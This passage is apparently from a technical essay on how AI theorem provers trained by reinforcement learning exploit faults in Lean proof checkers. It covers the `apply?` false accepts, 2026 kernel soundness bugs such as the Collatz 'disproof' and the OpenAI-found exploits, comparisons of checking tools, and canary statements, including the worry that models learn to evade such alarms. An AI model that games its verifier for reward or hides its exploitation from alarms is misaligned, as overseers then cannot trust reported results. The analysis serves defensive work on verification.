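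To settle the question, DeepSeek would have to count accepted proofs containing `apply?` in each round of expert iteration and at intervals during reinforcement learning. Nobody has published such counts. Outside researchers have the finished models but not the training code, and they can't reconstruct the earlier stages of training from a few final proofs.

### Whether the model was cheating

Zhu said the model had learned to exploit a bug in its proving environment. This describes its behaviour fairly, but it does not show that the model represented the proofs as false. A prover can write `apply?` because people use the command when they don't know which theorem they need, and it can write `Cardinal.toNat` because a problem is about the size of a set. If both happen to occur in one attempt, the filter accepts it, and training makes similar attempts more likely. This can happen even if the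 model has no information about Lean's error messages.

Every false accept of this kind must contain both `apply?` and an expression with an unresolved level, because the filter would have rejected an attempt with only one. The presence of both in every known example is therefore not evidence that the combination was deliberate, and published solutions can't show whether the model combined them by habit or by chance.

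To test whether the model had learned to combine `apply?` with an unresolved level, researchers could sample many attempts from the 7B model, including rejected ones, and count how often each occurs alone and how often they occur together. If each appeared in 1 percent of attempts, independent use would put both in about one attempt in 10,000. A much higher rate would suggest that the model had learned the combination, provided the researchers compared attempts at the same problem. Otherwise, both might just be common on problems about the sizes of sets. It would also help to know whether the model used `Cardinal.toNat` in problems that have nothing to do with counting. Zhu thought that it had appeared "completely out of the blue" in the printed examples, but nobody in the two threads measured this.

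Even a learned combination would not show that the model distinguishes a false accept from a sound proof. Researchers usually look for such evidence in a model's written reasoning, but in direct mode the 7B model writes code without reasoning first. They could instead test whether its internal activations differ between the two kinds of proof, and whether changing those activations makes the trick more or less frequent. They can run these experiments on the released model, but the results would describe only the end of training, not what the model represented when the filter first rewarded the trick.

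## Errors in the proof kernel itself

A soundness fault is an error in a kernel that lets it accept a proof of a false statement. One such fault usually makes every statement provable, as a false axiom does.

A soundness fault is worse than the lost warning behind DeepSeek-Prover-V2's false accepts. There, Lean never added the theorem to its environment, so looking it up or using it in a later proof revealed that it was missing. After a soundness fault, the false theorem is in the environment, and later proofs can build on it. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), a notice to a security mailing list, describes a Lean file that proves 0 = 1. The command `#print axioms` listed no axioms for the proof. A tool that rechecks finished declarations with the same kernel also accepted it, because the second run has the same bug.

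An axiom audit and a check that the theorem exists give no protection against a soundness fault in the kernel. Such a fault can also let the kernel accept an invalid proof of any statement in the training set, including false statements that would otherwise only waste attempts.

### Whether an exported proof carries the fault

A Lean file can run programs, called metaprograms, as it compiles. These normally run in the same process as the kernel and share its memory. Some soundness faults can be exploited only by a hostile metaprogram running in the kernel's process.

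Trainers can block such programs by exporting the proof and checking it with a kernel in a separate process. As *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* explains, the export is a text file that lists the finished declarations and contains no code to run. Checking the export separately eliminates faults that depend on interference with the running kernel. But if the kernel mishandles a certain kind of declaration, the export will still contain that declaration, and every copy of the same kernel will accept it.

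Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0, from 10 August 2026, sort twelve kernel changes by this distinction. Five repair soundness faults, and another repairs a possible one. Only two of the five faults also affected comparator, which works from an export and is the recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs. The other six are precautions and smaller corrections.

An in-process kernel fault adds little risk to a training system that compiles and checks each attempt in one process, because a hostile program there can already get bad proofs accepted by cruder means. Checking exported proofs closes that route, so the faults that matter in such a system are those that an exported proof can still trigger.

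### Searches from March to July 2026

Lean's kernel had a good record before 2026. According to *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), nobody reported a soundness fault in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its release history. Carneiro had also proved that Lean's logic is consistent if a strengthened form of standard set theory is, but programming errors can still make a kernel depart from its logic. Coq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs.

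In March 2026, Tristan Stérin and Claude Opus 4.6, with hints from experts, found seven proofs of `False` in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. Finding none in Lean was weak evidence that its kernel is sound, since the search may have missed errors. The hints make it hard to tell how much the model could have found alone.

*Who watches the watchers* reports an April experiment in which a Claude agent tested a compression program, written and verified in Lean, with more than 105 million runs on unusual inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the low-level code that manages memory for compiled Lean programs. The error affected every version of Lean up to then. This was not a proof of `False`, but the official kernel uses the same runtime.

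The first of the summer's kernel repairs came on 22 July, in Lean 4.32.1. Patrick Hulin found the fault with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. A finished definition should not contain a variable it does not introduce. The kernel checked this for ordinary definitions and theorems, but not for "opaque" definitions, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs. According to the release notes, only hostile code running in the kernel's own process could exploit the omission, so comparator was safe.

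### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that repeating a certain procedure on any positive whole number always leads to 1. The procedure halves the number if it is even, and multiplies it by three and adds one if it is odd. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and it passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Kumar used the fault "cheekily" to help launch his company. The company uses Candle, a proof checker he co-wrote that has its own correctness proof.

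Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` on 28 July and reported it. Lean's developers proposed a repair within an hour and released it the same day in version 4.32.2. (Brossard's notice of 2 August wrongly states that no stable release contained the repair.)

The fault was in the kernel's treatment of nested inductive types. Such a type, defined by the ways to build its elements, is nested if it also appears inside another type within its own definition, as in this harmless example:

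```
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

This defines a tree as a node that holds a list of smaller trees. The definition is harder for the kernel to check because `Tree` appears inside `List`. The kernel therefore replaces `List Tree` with an auxiliary type, a list that can hold only trees, and checks the simplified definition.

Some types also have a parameter that does not affect their contents, which the developers call a phantom parameter. In a type of coloured lists, for example, every list has a colour, but its entries do not depend on that colour. The auxiliary type that the kernel builds for a coloured list of trees does not mention the colour. The kernel checked only the auxiliary type, so it never checked that the colour was a valid expression.

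Kumar's proof had an invalid expression in that position. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, the expression extracts a component from a value of one type as though the value belonged to an unrelated type. Once the kernel accepted a definition containing this expression, the proof could use the definition to derive `False`.

Lean's front end does check the colour, so typing such a definition in the usual way produces an error. Kumar's file used a metaprogram to pass the definition directly to the kernel. The metaprogram was needed only to create the definition, which then became part of the exported proof. Comparator therefore offered no protection, as Lean's developers acknowledge in their notes on version 4.32.2.

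### Why nanoda accepted it too

According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, two unrelated errors caused the double failure. Lean's kernel never checked the invalid expression. Although nanoda did check the phantom parameter, it checked the expression incorrectly because it did not verify the type name attached to the operation that extracts a component from a structure.

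Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's error, and a repair was available a week before Gopinathan reported Lean's. The disproof passed only the older version of nanoda. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had read Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's repair, suggested that both errors were discovered at about the same time because models had become good enough to find them.

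Brossard's notice describes the mismatched extraction as a fault in Lean's kernel, and so does VulnCheck's vulnerability record of 20 August, *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026). A reader of either could conclude that Lean and nanoda shared one mistake. The developers' version is more convincing because it explains why fixing nanoda alone made it reject the proof.

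### Three more routes to `False`

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, said of the Collatz case, "This is going to keep happening." Soon afterwards, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove `False`. Lean's developers fixed them in version 4.33.1, released on 21 August.

One fault was in how Lean's kernel stored the results of its tests for whether two expressions are equal by definition. The test gives no false positives, but it sometimes fails to recognize a true equality. For example, it might confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, but fail to confirm that a equals c. The kernel stored confirmed equalities in groups, so once it had confirmed the first two, it also treated a and c as equal. That answer is correct, but it made the result depend on the order of earlier tests. According to Lean's notes on version 4.33.1, a crafted input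 could exploit this while the kernel was generating the induction rule for a new type. The rule's stated type then disagreed with its actual behaviour, which made it possible to prove `False`. An OpenAI agent built two different exploits from this fault.

Another fault could let users extract data from proofs in ways Lean is meant to forbid. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. One proof that some number has a property could use 0 as its example, and another could use 1. If users could extract the example from each proof, equal proofs would give different numbers, and 0 would equal 1. The kernel therefore forbids such extractions. To apply this rule, it has to work out whether an expression is a proposition. When this calculation got stuck, the kernel assumed the expression was not a proposition instead of reporting an error, so it did not apply the rule.

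The remaining fault was in memory management. Lean's runtime counts how many references each object has and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The counter had only 32 bits, so a proof that created enough references could make it wrap around. Lean would then free an object still in use. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use the corrupted memory to prove `False`.

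The same release required a newer version of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with large numbers. Older versions contained errors that could give the kernel wrong results in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases had used one of those versions. The Fermat "proof" that Trail of Bits published in September relied on compiled code, not on an error in the kernel.

In their 14 September notes on version 4.34.0, Lean's developers stress that all three OpenAI cases need deliberately constructed input. Someone who checks only their own ordinary Lean files has little reason to worry about these cases. The developers also added precautions, including a second check of the induction rules that the kernel generates.

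### What the cases imply for a training loop

None of these faults is known to have come from a prover training on its own proofs. As far as anyone has reported, Stérin, Hulin, Kumar and Selsam were all working with AI systems outside such training. But one participant in the wager *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* thinks it is unclear whether OpenAI deliberately looked for all the faults it reported or found some when a model exploited them for reward. Lean's notes attribute the three faults above to "AI adversarial testing", which suggests a deliberate search.

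A prover is much less likely to find one of these faults by accident than the `apply?` fault, which needed only two ordinary pieces of Lean in the same proof. The Collatz proof required a specially built definition, a metaprogram to bypass the front end, and an invalid expression disguised well enough to pass. Sampling 16 short tactic proofs per statement will almost never produce all three together.

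Deliberate search is different, and the 2026 cases show that general-purpose models can help with it. Rute warned in May 2025 that a model trained by reinforcement learning could easily find ways to trick Lean and learn to apply them repeatedly. He was writing about tricks outside the kernel, but the argument applies more strongly to a proof of `False`, which can be used to prove any statement and so meets the condition under which the false share grows from round to round.

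A model may not have to discover a fault itself, because Kumar's repository and Gopinathan's short proof are public and future models may well train on them. Training systems often run old versions of Lean, as DeepSeek's did. A system that still used a version from before July 2026 would accept a published proof of `False`.

People found the flaw in the Collatz proof within three days because a refutation of a famous conjecture attracts expert readers. A prover in training would more likely use the same trick on thousands of routine exercises that nobody reads. Two people disagree about how reliably human review will catch flaws even in prominent results. They have bet $256 on whether, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator will withstand at least 48 hours of discussion by experienced Lean users before someone finds it flawed.

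The participant who expects reviewers to succeed points out that such tricks tend to be brittle. If someone writes the Collatz definition as ordinary source code and compiles it, the front end rejects it. Trainers could automate this test. Loops that attempt both proofs and disproofs, as AlphaProof's does, have another warning sign. If the filter accepts proofs of both a complete theorem and its negation, something in the checking must be wrong.

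### Several independent kernels

In *Who Watches the Provers?*, de Moura proposes checking proofs with several independent kernels. Disagreements between two kernels expose faults that neither would reveal alone, according to a Lean presentation from June 2026. The approach assumes that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

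The Collatz case partly supports this answer. Brossard concluded that independent rechecking had not been sufficient. The developers concluded that it still works, because the disproof depended on separate errors in two programs, but that users must keep both programs up to date. The developers' conclusion is stronger, because the version of nanoda current on the day Kumar published the disproof would have rejected it.

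The August faults are a harder test. The table compares how two other checkers fared.

| Fault in the official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked phantom parameter (Collatz) | accepted the proof in an older version, through a separate error | affected |
| Order-dependent equality test | rejected both exploits | not reported |
| Stuck test for propositions | accepted the proof | believed unaffected |
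| Overflowing reference count | unaffected | probably affected, as it runs on Lean's runtime |

The stuck test is the most serious problem for the many-kernels answer. Both nanoda and the official kernel accepted the same bogus proof, which, unlike the Collatz proof, did not depend on an out-of-date checker. The two kernels apparently contained the same mistake, which can happen when different programmers implement the same difficult rule.

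Kernels are more directly connected when one copies code from another. Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean, while the official kernel is in C++, but he ported the official code for inductive types and the Collatz fault came with it. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests checkers against one another, lists many kernels, some of them related. For instance, its page on sonanoda describes that checker as a modified copy of nanoda. The list therefore contains fewer independent checkers than entries.

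When a training loop checks proofs with two kernels, the number of false accepts depends heavily on how independent the kernels' faults are. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 exploits a fault in kernel A, and the same fraction exploits a fault in kernel B. If these events were independent, one attempt in 100 million would exploit both, and a round of 28 million attempts like Goedel-Prover's would have about a one-in-four chance of producing a false accept. If 1% of the attempts that wrongly pass A also wrongly passed B, each round would produce about 28 false accepts.

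Requiring both kernels to accept a proof also keeps training from reinforcing attempts that get past only one of them, because those attempts earn no reward. This benefit would disappear if trainers gave the model a separate reward for each kernel or let it see which one had rejected a proof.

The Lean Kernel Arena helps prevent old faults from returning. By late November it had 97 tests that a checker should reject and 150 that it should accept. In its August results for the Collatz test, 15 of the 19 listed checkers rejected the bad definition. The two that accepted it were an old release of the official kernel and a program called "parse-only", which, judging by its name, only reads the file. The arena's results show which known faults a kernel avoids. Most of the 15 may have passed the Collatz test only because their developers knew about the case.

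### A kernel with less in it

The other answer is to put less in the kernel. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, discusses the Collatz case in *Why is it all in the kernel?* on his blog, Machine Logic. He notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and that another could turn up at any time.

Isabelle follows an older design. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* explains that in this design a program can obtain a theorem only by calling a small set of trusted functions, each applying one rule of logic. Tactics combine these functions but cannot create theorems in any other way. Isabelle also constructs its inductive types outside the kernel, from simpler definitions that the kernel checks.

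This approach would handle the Collatz case better than a second kernel would. Suppose Lean's front end translated each nested type into simple types and the kernel accepted only those. An error in the translation might then give the user the wrong type or an error message, but it would not by itself yield `False`, because the kernel would fully check every definition the translation produced. An invalid colour would either disappear in the translation without causing harm or fail the kernel's check.

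Lean 3 kept nested types out of its kernel, so they only imitated ordinary inductive types, and every tactic had to maintain the imitation. Lean 4 moved nested types into the kernel, which made them more convenient but added the code that later failed. Moving them back out now would affect a large library and many users' proofs.

A smaller kernel would not have prevented all the August faults. The reference-count error was in the runtime, so it could still affect a tiny kernel built on that runtime. The ban on extracting data from proofs is part of Lean's logic, so any Lean kernel has to enforce it in some form. Removing fast arithmetic would end the dependence on GMP, but proofs with large numbers would take much longer to check.

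The older design also makes outside checking harder, because a system that only calls trusted functions need not leave a complete record of the proof. Lean produces a complete proof term that trainers can store, export and check with another program. But a team can combine a small kernel with exported proofs.

Breitner's lean-inductive-models translates Lean's inductive types into simpler ones after Lean has created them, so that another checker can test the simpler versions. Users keep the convenient types, and errors in the kernel's special treatment of them become easier to detect. The program caught both of OpenAI's exploits of the equality test.

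### Kernels with a soundness proof

One can also prove that a kernel has no soundness faults. Carneiro began lean4lean partly to do this, but the proof was incomplete when Kumar published his disproof. Nested inductive types were among the last parts without a formal treatment, so the proof did not cover the code that failed.

By November 2026, two kernels, con-leche and con-ron, had formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. They were first used prominently on a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had produced with Claude. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities jointly stated "full confidence" in the result. The communities had run several kernels, including these two, on an export that could not execute any code. According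 to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, all 175,187 modules had compiled by 22 November, while the official kernel was still rechecking the complete export.

A soundness proof for the kernel would have exposed an omission like the one in the Collatz case, because the proof could not be completed for code that skips a necessary check. But such a proof normally covers only the kernel's source code, not the compiler, the runtime or the hardware. For example, the verified code of the compression program that Claude tested in April was free of memory errors but ran on a faulty runtime. con-leche is written in Lean and con-ron in Rust, so running both on the same export reduces dependence on any one runtime.

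## What stricter proof checking catches and misses

Even a kernel with a soundness proof judges only what it receives. DeepSeek's filter accepted theorems that never reached the kernel, and a file can also send the kernel a different theorem from the one the trainers set. A strict check therefore controls what goes into the kernel as well as recording its verdict. It has six steps:

1. The trainers write the theorem's statement in a separate file that the prover cannot change, with `sorry` in place of a proof.
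2. They compile the prover's file in a sandbox, which blocks the network and limits which files a program can alter.
3. They export the finished definitions and proofs as text.
4. A kernel in a process that has never run the prover's code rechecks the exported declarations.
5. The checker looks up the theorem by name and compares its statement, including every definition the statement uses, with the trainers' version.
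6. It lists the axioms behind the proof and compares them with an allowed set.

Comparing only the text of the two statements would not be enough. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives an example much like this:

```
local instance instNatAdd : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

The first line makes `+` mean multiplication in the rest of the file. Lean then correctly proves that 1 × 0 = 0, but displays the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0. The project builds without errors, and neither `#print axioms` nor lean4checker reports a problem. Comparing the definitions exposes the change, because the trainers' statement uses ordinary addition.

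### Three tools

lean4checker performs only the recheck. It reads the compiled file that Lean saves after a build and sends the declarations through the kernel again. According to the Lean manual, this catches theorems that a program added without the kernel's approval, and mistakes in how Lean keeps track of the kernel's results. But lean4checker has no information about which theorem the file should contain. Mario Carneiro pointed out in Rute's thread that an empty file would pass.

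SafeVerify, by GasStationManager, takes two compiled files, one with the trainers' statements and one with the prover's work, and rechecks both as lean4checker does. For every declaration in the trainers' file, it then looks for one with the same name, kind and type in the prover's file, and it allows only the three standard axioms. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package directory, SafeVerify does not recheck imported files or protect the machine while the prover's file compiles. PutnamBench's maintainers have used it on some solutions submitted to their leaderboard.

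comparator covers all six steps. Henrik Böving developed it at the Lean FRO, the organization that maintains Lean, originally for a series of AI mathematics competitions. Unlike the other two tools, it never loads the prover's compiled file into its own memory and works only from the text export. Reservoir's *Comparator* describes an option to run the independent kernel nanoda as well, though the sample configuration leaves it off.

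The table shows how the documented kinds of failure fare.

| Failure | Step that stops it | lean4checker | SafeVerify | comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `apply?` fault in Lean 4.9.0 | looking up the theorem | misses | catches | catches |
| Changed meaning of `+` | comparing definitions | misses | catches | catches |
| Extra axiom, including `sorryAx` | axiom list | misses | catches | catches |
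| `native_decide` | axiom list | cannot check it | rejects every use | rejects every use |
| Hostile program that adds an unchecked theorem | recheck | catches | catches | catches |
| Hostile program that alters files or corrupts stored data | sandbox and text export | misses | misses some | catches, if the sandbox holds |
| Kernel fault that survives export | only a second kernel without the fault | misses | misses | misses with one kernel |
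| Vacuous statement | none | misses | misses | misses |

Lean users tested lean4checker on the failures in the first two rows. Most of the other entries follow from the tools' documentation, not from published tests.

The strict rule on `native_decide` also rejects sound proofs. Axiom Math, a company that offers proof checking as an online service, lets users permit the tactic's axioms by matching a pattern in the axioms' names. Its *verify proof* advises against this for untrusted code, where the names could be faked. Reservoir suggests a separate program that replaces uses of `native_decide` with explicit proofs, which SafeVerify can then check.

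Vacuous statements get through because every step compares the proof with the formal statement, and the error is in the statement itself. A similar problem occurs when the prover has to supply an answer. For example, the trainers might leave a proposition blank and ask for a proof that it is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis, hoping for "true" or "false". The prover can fill the blank with the Riemann Hypothesis itself, which makes the equivalence trivial. Reservoir gives this example and says that such answers always need an additional verifier, possibly a person.

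### Whether comparator would catch the `apply?` fault

Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend comparator, but say it does not address the `apply?` fault, because the fault "operated below the tactic layer". Lean users had taken a different view of such checks in a May 2025 thread. Rute argued that lean4checker was insufficient because it did not test whether the theorem existed, and GasStationManager listed this test among the few things a safe checker had to add to lean4checker.

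The Lean users' account is more convincing, and the appendix by Ammanamanchi and colleagues supports it. They explain that Lean 4.9.0 dropped the theorem before it reached the kernel. The compiled file therefore contains no theorem of that name, and SafeVerify has an error message for this case, "declaration not found in submission". Similarly, comparator must find the theorem before it can compare the statements. Both tools examine what Lean produced, so it does not matter which layer of Lean the fault was in.

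Comparator does not repair Lean's front end, so someone who looks only at the editor would still see no error. If this is what Ammanamanchi and colleagues meant, their objection applies to every external checker. Nobody seems to have published a run of comparator on the original proofs, and the tool is much newer than Lean 4.9.0, so the conclusion is based on comparator's documented steps.

Looking up the theorem would not be enough in later versions of Lean. Vamshi and Yang ran their audit in Lean 4.15.0, which keeps such a theorem in the environment and records its gap as `sorryAx`. The theorem exists and its statement matches, but the axiom list reveals the gap. This explains why they found a forbidden axiom where the 2025 proofs gave an unknown name, but not why their usual check missed the `sorry` warning.

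### A proof that passed SafeVerify

In May 2025, GasStationManager wrote that SafeVerify covered every potential exploit he knew of. Eight months later, *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) presented a Lean "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that passed both lean4checker and SafeVerify. `#print axioms` listed only `propext`, one of Lean's three standard axioms.

A program in Hanson's file built a malformed number, one that Lean's ordinary rules for natural numbers could not produce, and passed it directly to the kernel. The kernel's fast arithmetic then gave contradictory answers about the number's size. The compiled file preserved the malformed number, so rechecking that file gave the same result. Exporting the number as text turned it into an ordinary number, for which the argument failed, so comparator rejected the proof.

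GasStationManager published a repair five and a half hours after Hanson's post. He had always intended SafeVerify to reject definitions marked `unsafe`, which can break Lean's rules, and Hanson's program needed one. But SafeVerify tested for them after the recheck, which had already skipped them. The repair moved the test before the recheck.

Böving argued in the thread that the malformed number was one case of a larger problem. Loading a compiled file places its contents directly in memory, and the kernel relies on Lean having built everything there correctly. An attacker could construct other malformed objects, so in his view the only consistent defence is not to load compiled files from untrusted sources. This is a good reason to prefer a text export, which protects even against malformed objects nobody has thought of yet. Hanson found his example by hand, and there is no report of a prover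 finding anything like it in training.

### The cost of a strict check in training

Rute describes four levels of checking, from fastest to most reliable:

- reading the messages from Lean's front end;
- building the file as a project;
- building it and rechecking the new proofs, while reusing stored copies of the library;
- rebuilding and rechecking everything, library included.

Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, objected that a full recheck is unsuitable for a training loop. Rute agreed that it should be reserved for final results and nightly or weekly tests, but he thought the third level might be fast enough for training. Neither said how long checking takes per proof.

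A rough calculation supports Rute's hope, because only proofs that pass the fast check need the strict one. By its eighth round, Goedel-Prover had solved 915,700 translated statements, and the team kept one proof of each. If a strict check that reuses the library took one minute of processor time, the team's 8,000 processors could check all of these proofs in just under two hours, compared with ten hours for the ordinary checks on every attempt. If a proof failed the strict check, the team could try another accepted proof of the same statement.

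Reinforcement learning needs the check's result before the model's next update, so delay matters more. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 made 8,192 proof attempts per training step. Even if every attempt passed the fast check, running the stricter check on 8,000 processors would add about two minutes to each step, on the same assumption.

Running comparator safely may be harder than paying for it. Its guarantee holds only if nobody has already compiled the prover's file, or any other potentially hostile file, in the same environment, because that file could have altered the trainers' statement. A training loop violates this condition on its second attempt unless every attempt starts from a clean copy of the environment.

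Lean versions are another obstacle. In Rute's (2025) thread *Does anyone use Comparator?*, Hanson got the tool working only after switching to an older version of Lean. Kim Morrison then created a matching release for a newer version and arranged for future versions to get one too. According to Axiom Math's *comparator*, the company's hosted copy is slower and more thorough than its standard check but supports only Lean 4.21.0.

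If a team can run strict checks only at intervals, it can test a random sample of accepted proofs. If one accepted proof in a thousand is false, a sample of 3,000 has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one false accept. A smaller sample is enough for hard statements, because false accepts make up a larger share of their accepted proofs. If that share is 5 percent, 59 proofs give the same chance.

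A periodic check finds the fault only after the model has trained on it. In expert iteration, the team can then remove the false proofs and train again from the base model. In reinforcement learning, the wrongly accepted proofs have already changed the model, so the team must return to a version from before the fault first led to a reward.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues instead recommend using the strictest available check to decide the reward. This prevents more false accepts, but it also trains the model against that check, so proofs that exploit any remaining fault in it earn reward too. A check that never affects the reward stays useful as independent evidence. The best arrangement is probably to reward only proofs that pass a strict check, audit samples with a different kernel, and keep that kernel's verdicts out of training.

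### What recent provers have run

In Rute's thread in January 2026, Thomas Zhu, who had traced the `apply?` fault, described the checks used for ByteDance's Seed-Prover. His team had used neither comparator nor SafeVerify. For benchmark results, proofs had to produce no errors or `sorry` warnings and use only the three standard axioms. For final submissions, the team also checked that the proved statement was equal by definition to the original.

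The last test wrongly rejected a few proofs. For example, a standard header line that turns on classical logic could change a statement's internal form without changing its mathematical meaning. The team inspected these cases by hand and concluded they were not hacks.

Public results are increasingly checked with comparator. Lean's lean-eval leaderboard, which ranks AI systems on hard formalization problems, uses it to verify every solution automatically. The Lean FRO records that Anthropic's formalizations of new results on the Riemann zeta function passed comparator in August 2026. These are checks on finished proofs, and none of these accounts describes the filter the developers used in training.

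### Rute and GasStationManager on whether checking is enough

Shortly after Lean users explained the `apply?` fault, GasStationManager asked whether stricter checking would be enough. He agreed that trainers needed it, but he expected models to keep finding new flaws that trainers would have to keep fixing. He wanted training systems designed on the assumption that the checker would sometimes be wrong.

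Rute doubted that there would always be bugs. If a proof depended only on a small amount of heavily inspected code, there would be little to attack. Trainers could strengthen the checking further by using other kernels, periodically translating proofs into other systems such as Coq or Metamath, and formally proving the kernel correct. After that, he expected trouble only from something ingenious, such as exploiting a true bug in the kernel.

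GasStationManager replied that some users also have to trust the compiler. He also worried more generally that existing training methods "incentivize the models to break the proof checker", and that nobody would be notified when a model succeeded. Rute called these fair worries and added that formal verification could not be the only check, since most things in the world cannot be formally verified.

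Later events mostly support Rute's view of what kind of fault would remain. The publicly known ways to get past comparator since then have been kernel faults. But these faults have been less rare than his description suggests, and several appeared in the summer of 2026 alone.

GasStationManager has the stronger case on whether anyone would notice a model exploiting a fault in the checker. Ren and colleagues presented their model's wrongly accepted proofs as a new skill until outside readers examined the printed proofs. A smaller checker should have fewer faults, but it gives no signal when a model exploits one.

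### False statements as alarms

To get such a signal, GasStationManager proposed adding statements known to be false to the training set. He called them canaries, after the birds that miners used to detect gas. If the filter accepts a proof of one, the filter must be faulty. In another version, the trainers include both a statement and its negation, and are alerted if the filter accepts proofs of both. This works even if nobody knows which is false.

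The number of false statements can be small. Vamshi and Yang's results suggested that DeepSeek's 7B model produced roughly one false accept per 5,000 to 10,000 attempts on problems it could not solve. At the lower rate, 2,000 false statements with 16 attempts each would have a 96 percent chance of producing at least one false accept. Those 2,000 would make up about one in 900 statements in a set the size of Goedel-Prover's.

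However, a fault may occur only in certain areas of mathematics. The `apply?` trick required an expression with an unresolved universe level, so false statements about elementary inequalities might never have triggered it. The alarms should therefore cover the same range of mathematics as the rest of the training set. Even then, they cannot detect a vacuous or weakened theorem elsewhere in the set.

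Rute recalled that competitions for traditional automated provers begin with a similar test. He thought it would be harder with language models, which may not try to prove a blatantly false statement but may try one that is less obviously false. Mistranslated problems that the prover has already disproved could supply such statements, since they come from the same translator as the real problems and look like them.

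GasStationManager himself raised the main objection to the method. If trainers throw away every model that sets off an alarm, the models they keep may be the ones that avoid the alarms. He did not know whether this was realistic and asked experts in reinforcement learning to comment.

Suppose eleven training runs learn to exploit a fault. Ten use it on any statement, and the alarms have a 95 percent chance of catching each one. The eleventh uses it only on statements that look true, and the alarms have a 10 percent chance of catching it. After the trainers discard the runs they catch, an average of 0.5 indiscriminate runs and 0.9 selective runs remain. The total falls from 11 to 1.4, but the selective share rises from 9 to 64 percent. Discarding models still removes most of the problem, but a later absence of alarms is weaker evidence that no run is exploiting the fault.

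The selection is much weaker if trainers treat an alarm as evidence of a fault in the checker. They can find and repair the fault, then resume from a version of the model saved before it learned to exploit it. The trick then earns no reward, whether or not a model uses it selectively. Trainers should also exclude attempts at the false statements from the model's updates, because penalizing accepted proofs of these statements would directly train the model to recognize and avoid such statements.

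### A language model as a second reader

GasStationManager also suggested having a second language model read each accepted proof without access to Lean. Trainers could use a scoring rule that rewards this model most for reporting its true confidence that the proof is valid. He gave DeepSeek's faulty miniF2F proof to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 without training them for the task, and both pointed out that `apply?` did not finish the step.

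o3 and Opus 4 were less reliable in other respects. Zhu found that o3 reported several errors that did not exist, and that Opus 4 missed the rounding of 1/m to zero. Both models also rejected a valid DeepSeek proof that Lean had accepted, because they could not follow a long chain of tactics.

When GasStationManager asked the models to judge only whether each intermediate claim was correct, they approved the outlines of both proofs, including a claim that the rounding makes false, even though the prompt had told them to try sample values. He took their approval to mean that this claim was true and that `apply?` had been a failed attempt to prove it. Both models are from the first half of 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.
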